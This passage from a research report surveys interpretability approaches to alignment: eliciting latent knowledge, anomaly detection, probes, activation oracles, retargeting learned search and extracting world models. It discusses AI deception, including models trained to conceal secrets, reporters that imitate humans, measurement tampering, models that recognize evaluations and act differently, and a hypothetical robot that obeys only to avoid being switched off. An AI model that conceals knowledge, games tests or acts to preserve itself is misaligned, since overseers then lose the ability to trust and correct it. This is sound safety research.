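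Changing the model's activations could help engineers distinguish the guard's belief about the diamond from the diamond's actual location. If they change the activations that represent the guard's belief, the predicted footage should show the guard raising the alarm while the diamond stays on its pedestal. If they change the activations that represent the diamond, the footage should show an empty pedestal. This works less well for an imagined observer who plays no part in the events, because changing that observer's belief might not alter the footage. It also fails for any hidden fact that has no effect on the footage.

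Shiller's second challenge concerns facts that the system doesn't represent explicitly. A film rarely states how much time passes between two scenes, but viewers infer it from the context. A reporter has to make similar inferences from what it finds inside the predictor, and some of these are legitimate. The danger is that it might decipher only the easy parts of the predictor's state and fill in whatever would plausibly go with them, like a student who reads a few chapters of a novel and makes up the rest of the book report. A teacher can catch the student by reading the novel, but nobody has deciphered the predictor's state to check the reporter's answers against it.

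### Looking for the normal reason

According to Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the centre no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. By late 2022, its researchers had largely given up looking for a penalty that would favour the honest reporter. The centre's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the question they turned to, which is whether the predictor expects the diamond to appear on camera *for the normal reason*, rather than whether the diamond is there.

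The method starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these situations, the predicted footage has a specific pattern: millions of pixels, across several camera angles, are consistent with one unmoving object. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this pattern. The explanation might be that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. They then check whether the same explanation applies when a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond.

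The diamond normally looks the same from one frame of video to the next because its atoms stay where they are. If a thief replaces it with a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but this explanation fails. The image is the same because the thief built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly, since the usual explanation is that the arrangement of atoms survives small disturbances, and the swap is a large one.

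This approach is attractive when the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar, because nobody has to find its counterpart to "diamond". It also uses no reporter, so it doesn't depend on one being honest. However, harmless events can also trigger the alarm. If the owner moves the diamond to an identical pedestal for cleaning, the old explanation may also fail, and someone would have to decide how to respond without a reporter to explain what had happened.

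The centre suggested testing the idea on toy problems such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across this grid. Suppose a network predicts the readings of two sensors, and in every training example the second fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider travels between them. The test is to detect when two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. An ordinary trained reporter would probably solve this easily, because there is no reason simulating a human would be simpler than reporting the truth here. Comparing explanations is a harder way to solve it, but seems more likely to carry over to difficult cases.

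Nobody has yet shown that anomaly detection can do this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say how it would work. Anomaly detection involves checking whether an explanation still applies, so it requires explanations first, and finding them is now the centre's main concern.

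Its current research tries to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its weights instead of running it on samples. Suppose a system does something catastrophic on one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, and if the system could recognize tests, no number of them would be enough. The researchers hope to calculate the rate from the network's structure, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. Their guiding conjecture is that, for any type of network, such a calculation can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random weights. They already have a method that does better than sampling for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. The researchers plan to monitor training and record each new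 structure as it forms.

These explanations would be for computers to use. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation might be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. Unlike a reporter that answers questions in English, it would not have to put the network's knowledge into human terms. But somebody still has to define what counts as a catastrophe. The 2026 account says that the centre has spent very little time on this, and it describes distinguishing a good world from one that the user merely thinks is good as a real technical problem. The problem of the fake picture in front of the camera therefore recurs in defining the quantity to be estimated.

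In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director estimates that it has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The plan depends on every surprising behaviour of a network having a good explanation, which the director considers very likely, and on these explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviours themselves, which the director considers less likely than not. If the plan is going to fail, the director thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

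### Experiments with a known answer

Experimenters have mostly studied systems for which they already know the truth, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether their method worked. It is hard to judge whether a method would still work when they don't know the truth.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a language model's knowledge without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". It then trains a probe $p$ on the model's activations to minimize

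$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. Since no person supplies the answers, there is no human judgement to imitate. One might hope that only the model's own view of what is true is consistent enough to satisfy both terms.

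A probe trained to give consistent and confident probabilities to the "yes" and "no" statements can succeed without learning which is true. For example, it could give 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement if the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the training loss would be zero, its lowest possible value. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of the question. They also showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added irrelevant words or an invented character's opinion to the questions, the probe picked up those features instead. "What a typical person would answer" is also such a property, so the loss doesn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, even though no person labelled anything.

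Even when the probe separates true statements from false ones, researchers need at least a few known answers to tell which group is true, because replacing every probability p with 1 − p leaves the formula's total unchanged.

Mallen and colleagues ran a more controlled test with "quirky" language models, which they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. A probe trained on prompts without Bob could usually still recover the correct answer when Bob was present and the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging, since the probe had learned something other than how to predict the model's output. But the experimenters knew every answer, and they had added the errors to a model that could already do the task. If a system had learned to mislead people during its original training, a probe might not recover the truth from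 it as easily.

Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models of this kind to test whether a detector could flag the unusual contexts without anyone telling it what to look for. They tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective for all the models and tasks, and Johnston et al. consider the approach not ready for high-stakes use. Their detectors look for activations that differ from those in training. This is much cruder than the comparison of explanations the Alignment Research Center had in mind, so the result is only weak evidence against the original idea.

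The closest imitation of the vault is a set of datasets that Roger and colleagues published in 2023 for detecting *measurement tampering*. Each example is a text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a language model learns to predict the measurements. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them, and a detector has to tell these cases apart without seeing labels for the tampered ones. Several methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of a detector with access to the truth. The experimenters could score every attempt because they built the tampering into the data. But this limits the datasets to tampering that people can recognize when they construct the data, whereas the vault's worst plans are ones that people would not have thought of.

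### Models trained to keep secrets

A system might also know something, act on it, and deny it. Cywiński and colleagues built models like this for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One group of models has a secret word, such as "gold". Another follows an instruction that appears in its prompt in encoded form, and a third knows the user's gender. All of them were trained to conceal the secret when asked directly. The researchers released the models so that others could compare methods for extracting the secrets, including methods that search the activations.

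This setup is closer to the vault than a model that makes errors on cue is, because the knowledge affects what the model does but doesn't appear in its answers. Experimenters can also be sure that the model has the knowledge, which is rarely possible with an ordinary network. But they know roughly what they are looking for. If they expect a secret word, they can check every candidate, since there are a limited number of words. The vault's owner doesn't know whether to ask about the camera, the transistors or something that has no name.

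Concealment is also a different problem from the one that Christiano and colleagues started with. Their human simulator answers as a person would because such answers succeeded in training, not in order to hide anything, so it may show no sign of deception. This also limits probes for deception. A probe trained on statements that a model made after being instructed to lie might detect later lies of the same kind, but a human simulator may not represent its false answers as lies.

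### Networks that explain activations

The most direct attempt to build a general reporter is the *activation oracle*, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in English. Researchers run the *subject* model on some text and record its activations. They then insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of placeholder words, followed by a question. The oracle is usually a copy of the subject with a small set of added weights, and only those weights are trained.

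Unlike a probe, an oracle can take any question. It also takes little computation to train. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples, and training the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, took ten hours of high-end processor time. They also applied their oracles to modified versions of the subject without training the oracles further. This is an important test because the modification might have taught the subject something that was in neither the oracle's training nor the subject's original weights.

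It is less clear what the training teaches an oracle to do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the mix of examples for a later version: 37.5 per cent were questions about the user, 37.5 per cent asked the oracle to predict the text surrounding the recorded activations, 20 per cent asked it to predict the subject's reply, and 5 per cent asked it to predict the next step in the subject's written reasoning. Except for the questions about the user, the correct answer is always a piece of text, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like without knowing what the subject believes.

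An oracle could do well on all of these by inferring from the activations what text the subject had read, then answering as if it had read that text itself. It would be good at this because it is a near-copy of the subject. If asked what the subject believes about the diamond, it would make a sensible guess from the text, and on most questions the guess would be right. This is very close to the human simulator, with a language model in place of the person. To rule it out, researchers need cases in which the subject has information that can't be inferred from the text, which models with planted secrets can provide.

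Oracles can also fail to report information that is present in the subject's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether the activations represent a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and examines blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had additional training. If an oracle doesn't mention tampering, the activations may contain no sign of it, or the oracle may have a blind spot for it, and the vault's owner would see the same answer either way. A separate probe for tampering could help distinguish the two cases, but only after somebody had thought to look for tampering.

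*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that in tests of published oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's stated confidence isn't much help in judging whether its answer is correct, but a simple probe on its internal activations can predict this. Asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree should remove some random errors. It wouldn't remove the mistakes of an oracle that consistently answers as a well-informed reader would, because the oracle would repeat them each time.

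*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses oracles to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated, which matters a great deal for safety testing. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, ask the oracle whether the model thinks it is "in evaluation or in deployment", and compare how strongly the oracle favours each word. An oracle may favour whichever option it read last, which could be mistaken for a belief of the model being studied, so they ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results.

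The researchers developed the subject model specifically to study evaluation awareness, which gives them something to compare the oracle's answers with. With an ordinary model, they would know whether they were running an evaluation, but not whether the model had noticed. If the oracle answered "deployment" during a test, the model might have been fooled, or the oracle might have been wrong. The model's behaviour wouldn't necessarily show which, since a model that had noticed the test could act the same way as one that was well behaved anyway.

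## Retargeting an internal search

Wentworth proposes changing a trained system's goal, whereas a reporter is meant to extract honest answers from the system without changing its goals. If the proposal worked, people could direct the planning ability that training had produced toward a goal they had chosen.

### The proposal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers find a suitable concept and the search inside the system, then rewire the search or set its input so that it takes the concept as its goal.

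Suppose the warehouse robot's search reads its goal from a certain group of activations, and training has put "the inspector will rate this shelf as safe" there. The robot also has a concept for "this shelf will stay up", which it uses to predict accidents. Researchers copy this concept into those activations. The search then looks for plans that keep shelves up, using what the robot has already learned about brackets and loads.

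Some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis has to hold for the concept to exist, and the search has to be general enough to accept a new goal. For the second assumption, Wentworth relies on a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training may produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues its own goal by internal search.

Wentworth expects the practical version to be messier. Researchers probably wouldn't find the target ready-made and would have to write it in the system's own terms. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express this way than "human values". They would also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, even while the search was only partly formed, because a misaligned system might otherwise appear before they intervened. He worries more about choosing a target that fails gracefully if it is slightly wrong and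 that the system can retain when its ontology changes.

Wentworth argues that if either assumption is false, many other alignment schemes probably face serious problems too, and the system might not be very dangerous. The claim about danger holds only if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, which he offers as a possibility. A system that relied on a huge number of useful heuristics might be dangerous and have no search to retarget.

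### What counts as a general search

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines search as a process that accepts a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. This is broader than what many readers took "search" to mean, which was generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the shops, for example, notices that their calendar is nearly full, looks for a free hour, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time, without listing hundreds of possible trips.

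He gives two reasons why training might produce such a process. First, training favours compact solutions, and if the problems vary enough, one general procedure takes less space than many special ones. Second, searching is easier if a problem can be broken into smaller searches. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The same procedure can handle both only if it accepts different destinations, so a system that searches in this way must already take a goal as an input.

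In the comments, Ivan Vendrov questions the argument from compactness. He argues that if training favoured compact solutions so strongly, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but he says performance drops dramatically after about a halving. He also thinks the argument from smaller searches applies only to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly, and not to transformers. That restriction matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because everything it writes becomes input for the next pass through the same weights. Still, Vendrov came away thinking an internal search was considerably more likely than before.

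### Shortcuts tuned to one goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems people should worry about would contain a search of this kind. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he pointed out that a system limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, though it might compare ten or a million. Most of the work would then go into proposing those plans, and a new goal for the final comparison might not change which plans the system proposes. If the robot's habits produce ten plans that all turn the camera towards a different shelf, choosing the safest of them doesn't help much.

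Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own shortcuts. His example is A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. At each step, A\* explores onwards from the square $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the square and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps remaining. One way to get $h$ is to ignore the walls and measure the distance to the goal. This works for any goal, because the algorithm can calculate $h$ afresh each time.

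The disagreement is about whether a trained system would do this or store estimates for the one goal it has always had. Suppose a robot stands in the corner of an open floor seven squares wide and five deep, and has always driven to the far end of its own row. Engineers change its goal to the far end of its own column, four steps away. If the robot recalculates $h$ for the new goal, A\* explores four squares before reaching it. If the robot uses stored distances to the old goal, A\* must first explore all 28 squares in the four nearest rows. On a floor 700 squares wide, A\* would explore 700 times as many squares with the stored distances as with the recalculated ones.

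Wentworth thinks useful shortcuts tend to depend on the environment, not on the goal. For example, someone who is short of time should check their calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. Shah replied by distinguishing two designs. A system might *be* a search, with the whole network working towards one fixed goal. Training would then reward shortcuts that help only with that goal. Alternatively, a system might *call* a search as a subroutine, with another part of the system selecting which problems to pass to it.

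Wentworth had roughly the subroutine design in mind. Shah then asked what people would retarget, since some part of the system already keeps changing the search's goal. If they could replace that part with a fixed concept without crippling the system, why hadn't training already done so, with "reward" as the concept? Wentworth answered that they should change only the *outermost call*. If the robot is searching for a way to keep the shelves up, it calls the search again to get a new bracket, and again to find a clear route to the storeroom. Researchers would change the goal of keeping the shelves up and let the search keep setting the smaller goals. Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly work like this, and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

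They also disagreed about whether one could easily retarget an adult human. Shah doubted it, even given a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought one basically could, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. He pointed to a colleague who had been able to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas, among many other unrelated jobs. But an employer redirects people by asking them, and they agree for their own reasons. Their flexibility shows that people have a general search, but it doesn't show that their deepest goals are stored in a part of the brain that someone could edit.

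Shah's other objection is that retargeting needs interpretability to succeed almost completely. Weaker tools can still help other schemes, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. A debater that could prove only that certain neurons were active might still show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. That discovery would be of no use to someone trying to retarget a search. Wentworth agreed that the main points in dispute were this objection and whether a retargetable search exists.

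Another reader worried that a retargeted system would lose to systems with shortcuts built for their original goals. The reply was that, with good enough tools, people could retarget all the systems that mattered, and these would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. This reply seems right only if no developer keeps an unmodified system for its speed.

### The plan at the end of 2025

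The 2025 update to Wentworth's research plan, *The Plan*, still ends with looking through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retargeting the search, though he calls this a median plan among many possible ones. Nearly all the work he describes is on the earlier stages. His theory of natural latents can help identify which variables matter in a physical system, but it is much less informative about how a network would represent them. He describes how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment as a wide-open question.

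One reader of the update objected that the targets people care about most may be the least natural. Concepts such as love and humour might depend on having a human mind, and what people would value after long reflection might depend on it even more. An AI could learn an indirect description of those values, but even then the reader found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at it.

### Early experiments on mazes and chess

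In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway. The researchers found eleven *channels*, maps with one activation for each part of the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By raising a single activation in one of them, they could often draw the mouse towards the matching part of the maze without moving the cheese.

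The edits gave only partial control and didn't reveal a general search. The channels recorded where the cheese was, so editing them was closer to giving the mouse a false belief about the cheese than to changing its goal.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in the chess network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines the network with a hand-written search. They studied the network's choices without the search. They replaced activations on individual squares with activations from a slightly altered position, and found that the squares involved in the network's likely future moves were unusually important to its choice of the current move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but the researchers did not give it a different objective.

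### Planning in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game without a built-in world model or planner. The network runs three times before each move.

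The experimenters trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

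To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They edited the activations to mark the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added a direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random edits |
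|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, since it was still trying to get every box onto a target.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that a network of the same type represents its actions about 50 steps in advance. It also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later explained much of how the plan forms. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored from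 the previous step caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

The network's weights extend each path one square at a time and turn it where it can't continue straight. They therefore encode where a push will take a box, which is part of a transition function. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action by editing channels directly. They succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases with the channels that track boxes and 53.2 per cent with those that track the agent, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

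They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which seems fair because it builds candidate paths, rejects bad ones and chooses between the rest. It is much less clear that the network has a goal someone could replace. Training penalized the agent for every step, so it learned to prefer short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because all paths grow at about the same speed and the short ones connect first. To make the agent prefer long routes, an engineer would have to interfere with the search itself, because there is no stored preference to reverse.

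The engineer could still change how far the search reaches. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. These weights are specialized for pushing boxes towards targets, though, so making the agent keep boxes off the targets would probably require different weights, not just a new entry in a goal slot.

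### Planned rhymes and routes in language models

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Such insertions worked in most of the poems they tried.

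This comes closer to retargeting, because the model wrote a different sentence to reach a different end. In Wentworth's terms, though, the researchers changed the goal of an inner call. The outermost task was still to continue the poem, and the mechanism they found chose the end of a line. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the study's explanations hold only for the prompts it examined, whereas an analysis of weights covers every input.

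*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for longer plans in a language model that moves around a grid. It trains a decoder to predict the model's next ten actions from activations taken just before the model starts its written reasoning and again just before it acts. Comparing the two should help show whether the model settles on a route before it writes anything or works one out as it writes. But the decoder is trained to predict the actions the model went on to take, so high accuracy would show that the activations predict the route, not that the model had compared it with other routes or could use the same process for a different goal.

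### Goals that arrive as input

People routinely redirect AI systems by giving them new instructions. Shah accepts that a new prompt can retarget a language model, and that a new scoring function can retarget a system that tries many answers and scores them. If these methods still worked on superintelligent systems, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. Researchers need to edit a system's goal internally only if the system might not adopt the goal it is given.

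Suppose one robot's deepest goal is to carry out its instructions. A second robot's deepest goal is to avoid being switched off, and it follows instructions because disobedient robots get switched off. If a manager sends them to shelf 7 instead of shelf 4, both go to shelf 7. Now suppose researchers leave the instruction alone but change the activations that represent "shelf 4" to those for "shelf 7". Both robots again go to shelf 7. The edit has the same effect as a different instruction, so it doesn't show why either robot follows instructions. In the second robot, it changes only a subgoal.

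*Editing the Goal* (2026) makes this kind of edit to $\pi_{0.5}$, a neural network that controls a robot using camera pictures and a written instruction. The researchers leave the instruction's text unchanged and edit the activations for its goal word, for instance by adding the average difference between those activations and the ones for the goal word in another instruction. They make the edit at one layer, or at every layer from some depth onwards. They also extend it to the activations for the rest of the instruction, and then to those for the camera pictures. By the later layers, other activations may already carry a copy of the goal, so editing only the goal word's activations there might not redirect the robot. Even an edit that works perfectly changes only a goal that people could have changed by typing a different instruction.

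Some systems keep the goal separate from the world model by design. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) studies planners that use a fixed world model to predict each plan's outcome, then score the plan by how close that outcome is to a goal that people supply. The paper proves that such a planner can get stuck even when its predictions are perfect. For instance, a robot on the wrong side of a long rack has to move away from its target first in order to reach it. When the researchers gave the planners a nearby target taken from recorded experience, the same planners and models reached goals they had otherwise missed. So even if people know where to write the goal, a search may pursue some goals much better than others.

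### What the theorems leave out

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem can't show that a system has an editable goal, because it assumes an agent that takes goals as input. The agent doesn't have to plan with the model that an observer recovers, and the proof doesn't imply that a search inside the agent reads its goal from one place. In Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, the agent has only one goal, which could shape every part of the network without being stored in one place.

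The observer could not use questions to distinguish the three robots that made the same choices about a cracked shelf, but the robots differ in how easily engineers can give them a new kind of goal. Each received a threshold $k$ and turned left to aim for at most $k$ falls in ten attempts, or right to aim for more than $k$. Changing $k$ redirects all three. Suppose engineers now want the robot to turn left to aim for *exactly* three falls, and right to aim for any other number. The planner has a formula for the chance of at most $k$ falls, which is 0.650 for three and 0.383 for two. The chance of exactly three is the difference, 0.267, so the planner correctly turns right once engineers change the comparison it makes. The table contains only "left" and "right" for the old goals, so engineers would have to work out the new answer themselves and add a row. The small network's constants would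 be no more help.

To support retargeting, a selection theorem would need to show that training under realistic limits on size and computation produces a search that reads its goal from a separate place and uses shortcuts that still work when the goal changes. Wentworth's argument from compactness is an informal case for this result, but nobody has proved the result.

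## Extracting the model for use outside the system

Retargeting keeps a trained system running but changes its goal. If nobody can find a goal in the system to replace, people could instead extract its world model and never let the rest of the system act. These proposals differ mainly in who or what then makes the decisions, which could be people, a new planner, or an AI whose plans must pass a check against the model.

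### Using a network as a microscope

Chris Olah, who works on interpreting neural networks, suggested using machine learning as a microscope. Evan Hubinger described the idea, called *Microscope AI*, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Developers train a network to predict some body of data, then inspect its internals to find out what it has learned. People use those findings, rather than the network's outputs, to decide what to do, and the network takes no actions. Olah contrasts Google Translate, which outputs translations, with an interface that would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside Translate.

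In the warehouse, engineers might train a network on ten years of sensor records and learn from its weights that shelves tend to fall when a heavy delivery follows a cold night. They could test this claim with a thermometer and some spare shelves, without having to trust the network or their tools, and then reschedule deliveries. They couldn't check a reporter's answer that "this plan is safe" in the same way.

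The safety argument is that a network that only predicts has no aims to pursue. Developers would have to verify this, since training a predictor might still produce an internal search. They would also need much better tools than they have now. Olah imagines a kind of reverse compiler that turns a network into code people can understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expects networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, he expects the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

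### Building a new planner on the model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis proposes two ways to build a working agent from an extracted world model. In both, researchers would discard everything in the AI except the world model they have learned to read. They could then train a new policy on the model, rewarding it from the start for a target defined in the model's own concepts. They could also write a general search by hand and run it on the model instead. Ruthenis thinks that the search is probably fairly simple and that most of an AI's ability lies in what it knows.

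Extracting the model leaves behind the goals that the original AI acquired in training. This is the main advantage over adjusting the original AI, which may already have goals that distort the result. Candidate alignment targets include human values, obedience to what an instruction's author meant, and *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct or stop the system. If none of these works, people could still study the model for ideas. The model would stay at the level of ability it had when extracted, unless somebody also wrote a procedure for improving it.

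One reader objected that an agent's world model doesn't reveal its motives, since two agents with the same concepts and different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed that having a concept doesn't mean caring about it, and answered that the people who build the second agent would supply its goal. This answers the objection as stated, but the builders still have to choose the goal and make the new agent pursue it, and even a perfect world model doesn't solve either problem. A policy trained on the model could acquire an unintended goal in the same way the first AI did. The handwritten search avoids this because its goal is written directly in code, so it seems the safer of the two if anyone can make it work.

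The reader also worried about schemes that look as if they work but don't. A new planner makes this more likely, because it will favour plans whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose a warehouse has 100 shelves, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling when loaded, and the model's estimate for each shelf is as accurate as if it came from fifty trials. The estimates are right on average, but there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them is 2 per cent or lower, and a planner looking for the safest shelf will choose the one with the lowest estimate. The underestimate will grow as the planner compares more plans.

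### Checking plans against the model

The third use keeps a powerful AI in charge of planning but requires proof that its plans are safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network to do a task, using automated interpretability to extract the algorithm and knowledge it has learned, and rewriting these as ordinary code. An AI would then look for a proof that the code meets a specification. People wouldn't have to understand the code or the proof, because a short, trustworthy program can check the proof even if it was extremely hard to find.

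*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a more general scheme with a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier has to show that, according to the world model, the AI's behaviour meets the specification or the chance of a violation is below some limit. Experts could write the world model by hand or train it separately, but extracting one from a trained system becomes attractive where neither is feasible.

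Such a proof is only as good as the model. Suppose that, for any state, action and set of next states, the model's probability is off by at most $\epsilon$. Over a plan of $T$ steps, the errors can add up, so that

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + T\epsilon.$$

If the model's error is one in a thousand per step, a plan of 100 steps that looks almost perfectly safe in the model could still have about a 10 per cent chance of causing harm. More careful proofs could give a tighter bound because most steps are harmless, but only if we know that the model is accurate on the dangerous ones. The specification also has to refer to things in the model, so a mismatch between the model's concepts and ours can make a valid proof worthless.

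### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The clearest demonstration of the microscope idea comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

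AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search that tries out continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and a clearly worse line from the same tree. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that was consistently higher along the better line. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the two lines, the problem is

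$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps most entries at zero. (A $v$ of all zeros would solve the problem as stated, so the inequality must also require some gap between the two lines.) Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the better plan avoids, such as a threat to a piece. The researchers also compared the preferred line with worse ones that branched off a few moves later, to make $v$ less likely to mix several ideas.

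Most directions found this way could be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They showed another AI example positions for each concept and kept the concept only if the examples helped it learn to play similar positions. They also required that AlphaZero's own games capture the concept better than human games did. To decide where to look, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In two late layers, the count was higher for AlphaZero's games, which suggested that those layers might contain something new.

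The researchers then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried further positions. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the king. After the teaching, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

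This is impressive because ordinary probes fail when nobody can specify the concepts in advance, and here nobody had to. But the study had four players and no untaught group for comparison, so it can't show whether they learned the concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than whether the players won more games. The players learned from examples rather than a description, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

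The larger limitation for this report's question is that AlphaZero didn't have to learn how chess works. Its programmers gave the search the rules, so it could always compute the position that would follow a move. The researchers extracted part of what AlphaZero had learned about which plans succeed. That is useful knowledge about consequences, but it isn't a transition function, and a robot in a warehouse has no set of rules that could supply one.

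### Turning small networks into code

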